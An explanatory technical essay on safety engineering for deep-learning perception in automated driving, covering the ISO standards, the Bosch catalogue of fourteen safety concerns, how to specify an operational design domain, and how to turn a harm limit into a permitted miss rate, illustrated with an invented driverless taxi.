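# Safety concerns of deep learning in automated driving: operational design domains, data preparation and algorithm development

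## How errors of a learned driving system become hazards

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a car without continuous human supervision, within stated conditions. Engineers design the system for particular roads, places, weather, light and traffic, which together they call its operational design domain (ODD). The car industry describes the degree of automation with a six-level scale from the engineering society SAE International. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) distinguishes the levels by which tasks the driver and the system each perform. At Level 0 the driver does everything. At Level 1 the driver and the system share control of steering and speed. At Level 2 the system controls both, but the driver must still watch the road and step in when needed. From Level 3 the system also watches the road, and a person need only be ready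 to take over when something goes wrong. At Level 4 the system handles that case too, if necessary by bringing the car to a stable stop. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the system may drive.

This section uses an invented example of a Level 4 system, a driverless taxi that carries passengers around one city. All numbers about it are illustrative. The taxi's software has two main jobs, perception and planning. Perception uses data from cameras and other sensors to identify objects, lanes and free space, such as a person on the kerb eighteen metres ahead. Planning uses this information to choose a path and a speed, which the steering and brakes carry out. Some newer designs combine both jobs in one learned function that turns sensor data into driving decisions, an approach called end-to-end driving.

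The part of the taxi's perception that finds pedestrians is a deep neural network, a many-layered function whose parameters engineers fit to data instead of writing them by hand. They have little choice about this. As Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, point out, nobody can specify the appearance of pedestrians in all its variety well enough for a hand-written rule to recognise them every time. So the engineers collect images, and people mark the pedestrians in them, usually with boxes. Write x₁ for the first image, y₁ for its labels and f for the network. The network produces an output f(x₁), and a formula called the loss, ℓ, puts a number on how far that output is from the label. Training changes the parameters in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss, until the average over all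 N examples is small:

average loss = (1/N) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(x_N), y_N)]

Willers and colleagues describe the result of training as a set of correlations between pixels and bounding boxes. Where the training images poorly match the streets, these correlations can fail even when every part of the taxi is working.

### Errors without a fault

That last point complicates safety engineering, because the older rules for car electronics deal with malfunctions. ISO now splits the subject across three documents. ISO 26262, on functional safety, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed chip or a programming mistake. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned but the specification or the technical capability falls short. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles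 — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to the parts of a vehicle that use AI, and leaves the analysis of hazards at the level of the whole vehicle to them.

The boundary between the two older standards is fairly sharp. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) contains the requirements for hazard analysis but leaves out nominal performance, which is how well a system works when it has no fault. ISO 21448 therefore covers the case of a network that misses a pedestrian because its training images included too few people like her. However, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) endorsed the view that neither standard deals adequately with the particular problems of AI in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, a survey published a month before ISO/PAS 8800.

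ISO/PAS 8800 partly fills the gap, though perhaps less than an engineer would like. ISO considers the uses of AI too varied, and the technology too quick to change, for detailed requirements, so the document gives principles from which each project can build its own argument that its system is safe. It concentrates on machine learning in general and, according to ISO's summary, does not cover the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. The rules are also changing. ISO has marked ISO 21448 for revision, and *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* reached a new working draft in March 2026. On 7 October 2026 ISO registered projects for the first two parts of a full international standard on AI in vehicles. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* is on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* is on general requirements and the safety lifecycle.

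### From a weakness to a hazard

In the causal model of ISO 21448, such errors start with a functional insufficiency, a weakness in what a component can do that is present even when nothing is broken. This can be a gap in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign missing from those the car must handle, or a limit of the technology, such as the range of a sensor. The weakness can have no effect for a long time, until the car meets a triggering condition, a circumstance on the road that activates it. The component then produces a wrong or missing output, called an output insufficiency, which may lead to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, either by itself or in combination with wrong outputs from other components.

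In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and two fellow engineers at the car supplier Bosch (2024) add the source of a network's weaknesses to the start of this chain. They call such a source a safety concern. One example is training data that covers the operating conditions poorly.

The main example is a stop sign whose design is unlike any in the training data. The lack of similar signs in the data is the safety concern. It leads to a functional insufficiency, because the network generalises badly to signs of this kind. This insufficiency has no effect until the car reaches a junction with such a sign, which is the triggering condition. The network then fails to recognise the sign, so the planning software does not stop the car and it drives into the junction.

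Some errors do not lead to a hazard. If the network mistakes the unfamiliar sign for a different sign that also requires a stop, a test would record an error, but the car would still stop. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, similarly distinguish an error of the network from a failure of the whole driving system. They conclude that engineers can reduce the network's errors and can also change the rest of the system so that an error does less damage.

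Hazardous behaviour does not always cause harm. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. On an empty road, this is merely unpleasant. It causes harm only if something in the situation makes the braking dangerous, such as a lorry close behind, and the people involved cannot control the situation in time. At Level 2, a driver may be able to do so. A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, so safety depends more on preventing the earlier steps that lead to harm.

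Suppose the taxi's training images include very few people under open umbrellas, and its camera network has come to depend on seeing a head and shoulders to detect a pedestrian. A woman steps off the kerb holding an umbrella low enough to hide hers, and the network fails to detect her. The taxi still brakes if it also has a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and the software that combines the sensors gives the lidar enough weight. Otherwise, the taxi keeps its speed, and whether it hits her depends on how far away she is and whether she notices it.

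None of these links is certain to lead to the next. A network may well produce the right output for an image unlike anything in its training data. Abrecht and colleagues claim only that a safety concern makes wrong outputs, and therefore hazardous behaviour, more likely.

Abrecht and colleagues start from the sources of errors, even though wrong outputs are much easier to observe, because the same wrong output can have quite different causes. A network may miss a stop sign because the design is new to it. It may also miss an ordinary stop sign because someone has put up an adversarial patch, a printed pattern made to confuse networks. A check for unfamiliar inputs during driving is a natural remedy for the new design. For the patch, Abrecht and colleagues suggest training the network on such attacks or combining the camera with other sensors. An engineer who knew only that the network had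 missed a stop sign would not know which remedy to try.

### The fourteen safety concerns

Abrecht and colleagues list fourteen concerns and group them by where they originate.

| Group | Safety concern | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Open-world context | Highly limited specifiability of the ODD | Nobody can write down every property of the world that matters |
| | Insufficient coverage of the open-world ODD | A finite dataset leaves out parts of the operating conditions |
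| | Distributional shift over time | The world and the sensors change after training |
| Data and dataset preparation | Leakage in the development cycle | Information from the test data reaches development and flatters the results |
| | Insufficient labelling quality | Wrong labels distort both training and testing |
| | Susceptibility to data biases | Imbalances in the data give the network properties nobody intended |
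| | Domain mismatch | Development data differ from operating data in how they were captured or made |
| Network characteristics | Idiosyncrasies of the model building process | Choices of loss, architecture and training data have side effects |
| | Uncertainty quantification challenges | The network's stated confidence is a poor guide to its correctness |
| | Brittleness | Changes to the input that leave its meaning intact change the output |
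| | Incomprehensibility | Engineers cannot follow how the network arrives at an output |
| Analysis and evaluation | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | What engineers want, what they write down and what they get differ |
| | Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | Average scores ignore which errors are dangerous |
| | Unknown predictions for rare cases in the long tail | Tests contain too few rare cases to show how the network handles them |

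The grouping is meant to help a company assign the concerns to different people. The open-world and evaluation concerns apply to any component of an automated driving system, learned or not, while the other two groups are specific to deep learning. Data engineers, for example, can address problems with labels but cannot prevent changes in the environment where the system operates.

The list builds on one from 2020, in which Willers and colleagues, a Bosch team that included two of the four later authors, named nine concerns. Abrecht and colleagues kept six of these in much the same form and widened two, on confidence and on metrics. They split the remaining one, a very broad concern that the development data might not approximate the real world well, into four: limited specifiability, insufficient coverage, data biases and domain mismatch. They also added two new concerns. One, about model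 building, covers the training process, which the earlier team had treated as a black box. The other, about misalignment, arises because engineers never write the behaviour of learned software down directly and so have no text to compare with their intentions.

The 2024 definition makes a safety concern the source of a weakness in the network, but several entries in the longer list do not fit it well. A poor test metric, for example, makes it harder to find out how well a network detects pedestrians, but does not make the network worse at detecting them. The looser definition by Willers and colleagues also included characteristics that make safety hard to assess, so it suits the list better. The difference matters in practice because a better metric only reveals a weakness, while better data may repair it.

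The list also rests on discussion among safety experts and feedback from engineers. It does not rank the concerns by how often they lead to accidents. Sämann and colleagues, from the supplier Valeo and the carmaker Volkswagen, divided the subject differently, proposing five insufficiencies: a lack of generalisation, robustness, explainability, plausibility and efficiency. The Bosch engineers focus instead on why a network lacks such properties. The two lists overlap a good deal but differ most visibly on efficiency, which matters because detecting a pedestrian too late is as useless as not detecting one at all. Abrecht and colleagues accept this point but treat delay as one more property to test and do not give it its own entry.

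Ullrich and colleagues cover less than the title of their paper might suggest. They consider perception networks that learn from labelled examples, including variants in which some of the labels come from the data themselves. The networks produce detailed outputs, such as a box around each object or a class for each pixel, and have no memory between inputs and no feedback loop. Ullrich and colleagues also assume that the sensors and the intended use stay fixed. They exclude end-to-end driving because it involves other ways of learning and other challenges. This is understandable, since a network that steers the car partly determines what its cameras record next, and a small mistake may carry the car into situations absent from the training data. The exclusion is still a real limitation, because they see end-to-end learning as a promising route to better performance. Much of their list, such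 as leakage or brittleness, presumably applies to end-to-end systems too, but it was not drawn up for them and there is no reason to think it complete.

### Average error and risk

Training makes an average small, and the usual test scores are averages as well. Safety engineers want to reduce risk, which ISO defines as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Abrecht and colleagues use a common simplification in which risk is the product of exposure, meaning how often a situation arises, and severity. If one adds up over all situations, the difference is easy to see:

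average error = sum of (exposure × error rate)

risk = sum of (exposure × error rate × severity)

The average automatically accounts for exposure, because common situations supply more of the examples, but it accounts for severity only if developers include it.

Suppose the taxi company has two candidate networks and tests both on 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 9,900 are far away and 100 are close to the taxi and in its path. Missing a pedestrian has a severity of 1 if the pedestrian is close and 0.01 if the pedestrian is far away. As before, the numbers are illustrative.

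| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, far away | 200 | 100 |
| Missed, near and in the path | 1 | 10 |
| Share of all pedestrians missed | 2.01% | 1.10% |
| Misses weighted by severity | 3 | 11 |

Network B makes just over half as many errors as the other network but is clearly more dangerous, so a company that compared only their average error rates would choose the wrong one.

Willers and colleagues make the same complaint using the example of a car that travels at 30 km/h and fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. The car would need a minute to get there, so the miss will almost certainly do no harm, but common metrics give it the same weight as a miss directly in front of the car. Willers and colleagues conclude that such metrics inevitably make a network look less safe than it is. That seems too strong. It holds when most errors are harmless, but Network B shows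 that an average can also make a network look safer than it is, if thousands of easy successes outweigh its few serious errors.

Cross-entropy, a standard loss for classification, also does not account for how dangerous an error is. It depends only on the probability the network assigns to the correct class, not on how the rest is spread over the wrong classes. Labelling a person as "road" can therefore produce the same loss as labelling a bus as "truck", although the planning software treats road as drivable.

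Engineers can account for severity by giving dangerous examples a larger weight in the loss, or by showing the network such examples more often than they occur on the street, which Abrecht and colleagues describe as an adjusted exposure. Both methods require someone to decide how severe each error would be, and an image alone does not provide enough information for that. A pedestrian twenty metres away is in far more danger from a taxi travelling at 50 km/h than from one that is already braking. Adjusted samples also complicate testing. The standard statistical method for estimating performance on the road from test results assumes that the test cases are a representative sample of what the car will encounter. Willers and colleagues warn that adding rare, critical scenes by hand breaks this assumption, so the average test result no longer estimates how often the network will err in service.

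Leaving out rare scenes is not a solution, because they can contribute as much risk as common ones. At equal error rates, a situation that arises once in 10,000 trips contributes as much risk as one that arises once in 100 trips if it does a hundred times the damage. Driving has a long tail of such situations, which are individually rare but together important, and a development team has few or no recordings of most of them. The team then has to estimate both the exposure and the error rate from very little data.

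## Defining the operational design domain

A company can avoid part of this long tail by limiting the conditions in which its cars drive. A taxi that never enters a freeway does not have to handle a lorry shedding its load at 110 km/h, and its developers do not need recordings of such an event. They specify these limits when they define the ODD.

The usual definition comes from J3016, the SAE standard that also defines the six levels of automation. As Abrecht and colleagues quote it, an ODD consists of the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or a feature of one, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent.

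Under ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), one car can have several features, each with its own level and its own ODD. A Level 3 feature for traffic jams, for example, drives the car on a congested freeway, and a person takes over when the traffic clears. A driverless taxi has no one to take over, so its ODD has to cover the whole route of every trip.

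An ODD describes the conditions a system can handle, which may differ from the conditions in the city where it will work. The main standard for writing an ODD, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), usually cited as ISO 34503, uses the term target operational domain for the conditions in the city. These may include snow in January and a ring road with an 80 km/h limit, although the taxi can handle neither. ISO 34503 is inconsistent about how the two domains relate. In one paragraph, the target domain is often larger than the ODD, and in another, the ODD should generally contain the target domain. The first is probably the better prediction. Where conditions in the city fall outside the ODD, the company needs another safety measure, such as calling the taxis in before the snow arrives.

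### Scenery, environment and moving objects

The standard classification of operating conditions comes from the British specification PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), which divided them into three groups. ISO 34503 kept this division. The British Standards Institution (BSI) withdrew PAS 1883 in March 2025 and replaced it with *Operational design domain* (BSI, 2025), a guide to applying the ISO standard.

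Scenery covers everything with a fixed position, such as school zones, road types and surfaces, lanes, signs, junctions, bridges and roadworks. Traffic lights count as scenery because they stay in place, even though their colour changes. Environmental conditions cover the weather, particles in the air such as fog or smoke, the light, and connectivity, meaning the radio links and positioning signals that the car depends on. Connectivity can limit where a car is able to operate. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), for instance, treats the connection as one component of the ODD of a remotely driven vehicle. The last group, dynamic elements, covers other road users and the car itself, including its speed.

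Two rules in ISO 34503 make a short ODD more demanding than it looks. First, listing a general attribute includes everything the taxonomy places under it, so a company that lists "vulnerable road users" also accepts horse riders and people with reduced mobility. Second, listing a zone includes everything inside it unless the definition explicitly excludes something. If the taxi company wrote only "city centre", it would be promising to handle the tram crossings and the Saturday market.

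### Writing the taxi's ODD

The company first lists the attributes from the taxonomy that matter for its service. For each attribute it sets the permitted values, which may be a list (types of road) or a range (speeds). Next it states the exclusions and the dependencies, where the limit on one attribute changes with the value of another. ISO 34503 gives the example of a system that may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. The company must also decide how to measure each attribute. The standard requires every measurement to be objective, because the car or its dispatcher must be able to compare the conditions on the road with the ODD during a trip.

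For the invented taxi, the result might look like this. All values are illustrative.

| Group | Attribute | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Area | Streets in the mapped service area | All other places | Position on the map |
| | Road type | Paved city streets with a speed limit of up to 50 km/h | Freeways and their slip roads | Map, checked against signs |
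| Environment | Rain | Up to 7.6 mm/h (moderate rain) | Heavier rain | Mean over one minute, from a sensor on the car |
| | Snow | None | Any snowfall, and any snow or ice on the road | Weather service, road temperature, cameras |
| | Fog | Visibility of at least 200 m | Lower visibility | Visibility sensors in the city |
| | Light | Daylight, dusk, and night on lit streets | Unlit streets at night | Light sensor, map of street lamps |
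| Moving objects | Road users | All kinds, including children, cyclists and animals | None | None needed |
| | Taxi's own speed | Up to 50 km/h, or 30 km/h in rain above 2.5 mm/h | Higher speeds | Wheel sensors |

The row for road users excludes nothing. Although the company can keep its taxi off the freeway, it cannot control which pedestrians the taxi encounters, such as a woman holding a low umbrella. For a network that detects pedestrians, this kind of ODD limits the surroundings much more than the appearance of the people in them.

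The row for light lists more than "day and night" because those two categories omit low light. Khastgir counts ambient light above 2,000 lux as day, below 1 lux as night, and anything in between as low light. If the company permitted only day and night in this sense, it would exclude dusk and, after dark, most streets with working lamps, which usually provide more than 1 lux.

A table like this is easy to fill in, but as Khastgir points out, a checklist may fail to capture dependencies. In the taxi's table, one of them is squeezed into the last row, where a reader could easily miss it. A machine-readable form avoids the problem. In a simplified notation, three of the entries become:

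```
rain:
  unit: mm/h
  measure: mean over 1 minute, sensor on the car
  permitted: 0 to 7.6

snow:
  permitted: none

own_speed:
  unit: km/h
  permitted: 0 to 50
  if rain > 2.5: 0 to 30
```

Suppose the taxi is travelling at 42 km/h in 4 mm/h of rain. Each value is within its own general range, but a program that reads the last line will detect that the combination is outside the ODD.

In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) built such a form for the whole ISO taxonomy using Pkl, a language Apple developed for configuration files. Their template fixes the type and range of each attribute, and an engineer fills it in to create a particular ODD. Some entries, such as whether traffic drives on the left or the right, have no default, so the engineer has to choose. When Skoglund and colleagues entered a speed limit of 31 in a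 template with a ceiling of 30, the software rejected the file and reported the broken rule. This kind of check catches slips and contradictions, but it cannot show that 30 was a sensible ceiling. They also acknowledge that translating the ISO taxonomy into code without changing its meaning takes care.

The format must also specify how to treat conditions that nobody listed. Hail, for example, is not in the taxi's table. A restrictive definition includes only the listed conditions in the ODD, so the taxi must stop when hail starts, whereas a permissive definition includes everything that isn't explicitly excluded, so the taxi keeps driving. Skoglund and colleagues chose the restrictive definition, which seems right for safety, since after an oversight the company loses a trip instead of exposing people to an untested condition. This works less well for unlisted objects, such as a mattress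 on the road, because the taxi may detect that it has left its ODD only when the mattress is already in front of it.

### How "light rain" fails

Suppose the company had wanted a more cautious service and written `permitted: light rain`. A program cannot compare a reading of 4 mm/h with that phrase, and people will interpret it in different ways. A test driver may call rain light if the slow wiper setting is enough, while the dispatcher goes by the weather forecast. The test drives and the service would then unintentionally have different limits.

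Numeric limits make terms like "light rain" more precise. In Khastgir's optional scale, rain is light below 2.5 mm/h, moderate up to 7.6 mm/h and heavy up to 50 mm/h. But these limits are incomplete without an averaging period. If a shower brings rain at 12 mm/h for one minute, followed by nine dry minutes, the mean over the ten minutes is 1.2 mm/h, which counts as light rain, even though the taxi's camera has to work through a minute of heavy rain.

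Distance causes the same difficulty, because rainfall can vary over tens of metres. A gauge on a roof two streets away, or a weather radar that averages over a square kilometre, may miss the downpour on the car. The 2020 specification therefore required developers to state the time interval and the area with the number. The scope of the newer BSI guide includes detailed examples of how to do this for wind and rain.

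Even specialists struggle to do this consistently. An annex to the 2020 specification gives the ODD of a real trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park as both a checklist and text. The text permits rain of up to 10 mm/h but gives no interval or area. The checklist allows snow and standing water on the ground in "small depths only", without a figure. The text omits even this restriction and lists both as permitted surface conditions. A developer who worked from the text alone could reasonably conclude that the vehicle had to cope with water of any depth.

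### Choosing the limits

The standards leave users to choose the values of ODD limits, and even a precise limit can be badly chosen. Experts define most ODDs early in development by working through a taxonomy and drawing on their knowledge of the sensors, the vehicle and the place. They can therefore exclude a danger before anyone has recorded it, but they are less good at identifying dependencies between attributes. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, argue that the ranges of single attributes can be quite evident, but that the connections between them are almost impossible to define beforehand if they involve something as complex as the weather.

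Sometimes the law sets part of the ODD. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on motorways while a person stays ready to take over. Drivers may use them only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original 2020 version capped the speed at 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the cap to 130 km/h. Within these bounds, the manufacturer still defines its own operating conditions, including the weather. Road type and speed are convenient for lawmakers because an authority can check both without knowing much about the software. These limits don't help the taxi company much, because the ban on pedestrians removes the task its network has to perform. According to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026), the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems received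 formal approval in June 2026.

Another approach defines the ODD by estimated risk. Skoglund and colleagues describe a statistical method, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2020, that maps geographic regions and includes those with an acceptable risk in the ODD. The taxi company might estimate the expected harm per kilometre in each district and exclude the harbour because of its lorries and unmarked crossings. This ties the boundary directly to expected harm, but the company needs the estimates before its taxis have driven there. It could use accident records of human drivers instead, although a network may fail on different streets from those where people crash.

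#### Deriving an ODD from recorded data

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, turn the usual order round and construct the ODD from data that a company has already collected. They treat each recorded condition as a point whose coordinates are the values of the attributes, such as a speed and a rate of rainfall. Around each point xᵢ they place a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. For any new condition x, they combine all N functions into a single score between 0 and 1:

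α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

The condition is inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. If two recorded conditions lie close to the new one and contribute 0.6 each, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, which is higher than either contribution alone. The bells are wide where recordings lie close together and narrow around isolated ones, which limits how far a single odd recording can extend the ODD. To set the threshold, Christensen and colleagues hold back some of the valid recordings and choose a value that would wrongly exclude only a small share of similar conditions, for example 10%. If engineers know of conditions that must stay outside, the software shrinks the most influential bells until the scores of those conditions are low enough to exclude them.

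A simpler method would draw the convex hull, which is the tightest boundary without dents around all the points. Suppose the taxi company has recordings at 50 km/h on dry roads and at 30 km/h in rain of 7 mm/h, and nothing in between. The hull would also contain the halfway point, 40 km/h in rain of 3.5 mm/h, even though nobody has tried this combination and the table above forbids it.

Christensen and colleagues tested their method on two experimental systems that help aircraft avoid collisions, one by climbing or descending and one by turning. They knew the true limits of both systems, so they could check the results. For the vertical system, they used 622,110 recorded states. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the ODD, compared with 79% if it had accepted everything. But with the threshold set for 10% wrong exclusions, it accepted only 59% of the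 valid conditions for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one. The recordings did not cover large parts of the true ODD. In another test, the researchers deliberately excluded a region, and the convex hull wrongly accepted 55% of the points there, compared with 4% for the new method. The new method's rate fell to about 0.6% when they supplied examples from the excluded region.

So the method errs mostly by leaving out conditions that the system could have handled, which is the safer error. It is much less clear how well the method would work for driving. It expects continuous numbers, but some driving attributes, such as road type, are categories. A taxi also has many more attributes than the aircraft systems, so its recordings would cover the possible combinations much more thinly. Sparse data was already a problem in an artificial test with only five attributes. At a fixed threshold,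 the derived region overlapped with the true one by at most 3% with the standard setting for the width of the bell curves, and by up to 59% with a different setting.

Christensen and colleagues themselves raise a more basic objection to their method, which is that it finds conditions that are common in the recordings but not necessarily safe. If test drivers have often taken the taxi through a flooded underpass, flooded underpasses become part of the ODD. The researchers recommend using the method to supplement expert judgement, which seems right. The taxi's engineers can use it to find combinations inside their table that no car has driven, and then either collect the missing data or tighten the limit.

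#### Adding probabilities

An ordinary ODD specifies which conditions are permitted, such as a dry afternoon or a foggy night, but not how often they occur. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) adds this information. It uses the attributes to divide the ODD into classes, such as "night, moderate rain, pedestrian on the road", and assigns each class a probability.

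Ten attributes with five values each produce almost ten million classes, one for each combination, and nobody can estimate a probability for every one. Wiesbrock therefore asks the modeller only for the frequency of each value and a description of the dependencies, for example that temperatures are higher in summer. An algorithm then uses both to compute the probability of each combination. If it rains in the taxi's city during 10% of operating hours and 40% of operating hours are at night, rainy nights make up 4% of operating hours, provided the two are independent. If rain is more common at night, the modeller describes that relationship and the algorithm raises the figure.

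Wiesbrock uses the example of a network that distinguishes cats from dogs to explain why the frequencies matter. The network recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the accuracy would be 90.7%. A customer who wants to know how well the network will perform in Germany can use only the last figure. Similarly, an accuracy for "the taxi's ODD" means little until someone specifies how often each part of the ODD occurs.

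The main worked example is an ODD for automatic trains, with models of the track, the signals, the weather and the roads that cross the line. Ideally, Wiesbrock would divide the classes until the network is equally likely to fail on every case within a class, but he concedes that hardly anyone has the capacity to do this systematically. He thinks, based on earlier experiments, that even a rough model is better than testing all combinations equally often. This is plausible, but any error in the assumed frequencies will affect every result that depends on them.

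The probability of a condition helps estimate how much service time would be lost by excluding it from the ODD, though it doesn't determine where the boundary should be. If the ODD excludes rain above 7.6 mm/h and such rain falls during 0.3% of the year, a taxi that works around the clock loses about 26 hours of service, which the company can easily accept. At 3% it would lose 263 hours, and the company might want to extend the ODD. The frequencies also give the exposure used to calculate risk, but the severity has to come from another source.

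### Why no ODD is complete

According to ISO 34503, no practical ODD will cover everything that can occur where the car operates. The standard therefore calls for a fallback when the car is about to leave its ODD. A driverless taxi, for example, would slow down and stop in a safe place, a state that engineers call the minimal risk condition. The car must first detect that it is leaving its ODD, and researchers have begun to use networks that process both images and text for this. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) uses such networks to describe driving scenes in terms based on ISO's taxonomy.

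Adding a few forgotten attributes would not make the description of an operational design domain complete for a neural network. Abrecht and colleagues illustrate this with a single junction. Software that plans the car's path needs data on the lanes, the traffic lights and the positions of the road users. A neural network that processes camera images also depends on the lighting and on the colour and texture of every visible object. Adding more such details would eventually mean specifying individual pixels. A camera with two million pixels and three colour values per pixel, each with 256 levels, can produce 256^6,000,000 different images, a number with more than 14 million digits.

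The problem can also be put in terms of probability. Write w for a description in the language of the ODD, such as "pedestrian, night, dry, lit street", and x for an image. Then the probability that the camera records x is a sum over all descriptions:

p(x) = sum of p(w) × p(x | w)

The ODD restricts which descriptions w can occur, and a model like Wiesbrock's estimates their probabilities p(w). Neither specifies p(x | w), the distribution of images x that fit a given description. For example, a man in a reflective jacket under a street lamp and a woman in a dark coat between two lamps have the same description w. Their images are very different inputs to the network, and the second is probably much harder.

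A car can therefore be well inside its ODD in conditions far from any in its network's training data. The taxi is allowed to drive in rain of up to 7.6 mm/h. If all the training images were recorded in rain below 2.5 mm/h, the taxi may still drive in rain of 6 mm/h, even though the training data contains no examples of rain that heavy. Training images from outside the ODD, such as images of freeways that the taxi will never enter, are harmless and often useful.

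The units of an ODD add to the mismatch. An ODD may limit rainfall in millimetres per hour, but the network receives images affected by drops on the lens, spray from a bus and the reflections of headlights in puddles, all of which can vary a great deal at the same rate of rainfall. Khastgir similarly notes that visibility in fog describes what a human eye can see, so it applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. A visibility limit of 200 metres is reasonably informative about the taxi's camera but much less so about a lidar that works with infrared light.

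Abrecht and colleagues think that even a coarse ODD can guide the collection of training data, provided that the data come from many real-world situations, where the unspecified details get into the images by chance. From the taxi's table, the company knows to record at dusk, in moderate rain and in every district. The table does not mention umbrellas, wet coats or reflections, but a camera car that drives through the city in the rain will record plenty of them. On a test track or in a simulation, they appear only if someone thinks to include them.

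This is a good answer for details that are common under the listed conditions, but a weaker one for rare details. Suppose one pedestrian in 5,000 on a rainy day holds an umbrella low enough to hide their head and shoulders, and the company's recordings contain 10,000 pedestrians in the rain. The company can expect to have recorded two such people, but has roughly a one in seven chance of having recorded none.

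## Deriving safety requirements for a neural network

The taxi's ODD doesn't specify how reliable the taxi must be within it. No perception network detects every pedestrian, so the company has to decide how many misses it can accept. It starts with a limit on harm for the whole vehicle and derives from it a maximum failure rate for the network, which engineers can compare with test results.

### From harm to failures

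In ISO 21448, the acceptance criterion is the limit on harm, and a validation target is the value that tests must reach to support that criterion. The company can choose the principle behind its criterion. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual principles. A positive risk balance requires the system to prevent more harm than it causes. Others are based on comparison with an established system, on whether risk could practicably be reduced further, or on limiting the added risk of death to a small fraction of the lowest natural death rate.

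The permitted rate of deaths depends on whether the benchmark is human driving or natural mortality. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes the method behind BMW's first Level 3 system, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) suppose for illustration that ten people die in a billion hours of human driving. A system that has to match this may cause at most 10⁻⁸ deaths an hour. Their figures for natural mortality give a limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ for a car used 400 hours a year, which is 2.5 times as high.

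Suppose the taxi company settles on at most 10⁻⁷ serious pedestrian collisions per hour of driving, or one in ten million hours. All numbers about the taxi are again illustrative. The engineers then identify the behaviour that would cause such a collision, which is failing to brake for a pedestrian in the taxi's path. They do not yet ask whether the network, a programming mistake or a worn brake caused the failure. They can also leave out conditions such as rain for now, because these make a failure to brake more likely but do not change what happens after one. Werling and colleagues argue that this keeps the list of scenarios short enough to work through.

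For a hazard that arises in brief encounters, they calculate the harm as a product:

harm per hour = encounters per hour × P(failure) × P(collision, given failure) × P(injury, given collision)

The taxi meets a pedestrian for whom it must brake once per 100 hours. If the company cautiously assumes that every failure to brake ends in a serious collision, the last two factors are 1, and the tolerable probability of failure is

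10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 0.01 encounters per hour = 10⁻⁵ per encounter

The whole system may therefore fail in at most one encounter out of 100,000. In the BMW paper's own example, a traffic-jam system encounters a car standing partly in its lane once every 50 hours. If the system does not react, it always crashes, and one crash in ten is fatal. To keep this scenario within a limit of 10⁻⁹ deaths an hour, the system may fail in at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters, which is twenty times stricter than the limit for the taxi.

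An annex of ISO 21448 contains a similar formula, in which Putze, Westhofen and colleagues found several faults (*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, 2023). The formula does not sum over the different behaviours that can cause the same harm. The taxi could hit someone while reversing, or swerve into a person on the kerb, and if the entire 10⁻⁷ is allotted to failures to brake, none is left for these behaviours. The formula also makes the chance of injury depend only on whether anyone could control the situation, although it depends on the earlier steps too, since a failure to brake at 50 km/h injures people more badly than one at 20 km/h.

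Their most awkward objection is that the annex treats the other factors as facts about the world that can be obtained from field data, although they depend partly on the system. A taxi will have fewer encounters in which it must brake hard if it slows down beside parked cars, and more if it tends to take a route past a school. The figure of one encounter per 100 hours therefore rests on an assumption about how the taxi drives, and the company has to check it again whenever the planning software changes.

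### Sharing the budget

The taxi has a second layer, a simple emergency brake that relies on lidar and works separately from the camera network. A collision requires both layers to miss the pedestrian:

P(both miss) = P(network misses) × P(second layer misses, given that the network missed)

If the second layer is independent and catches 99% of the network's misses, the last factor is 0.01 and the network may miss 10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.01 = 10⁻³ of the pedestrians. If weaknesses that both layers share reduce the second layer's catch rate to 90%, the factor is 0.1 and the network may miss only 10⁻⁴ of them.

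| Network's misses caught by the second layer | Misses the network is allowed |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 1,000 |

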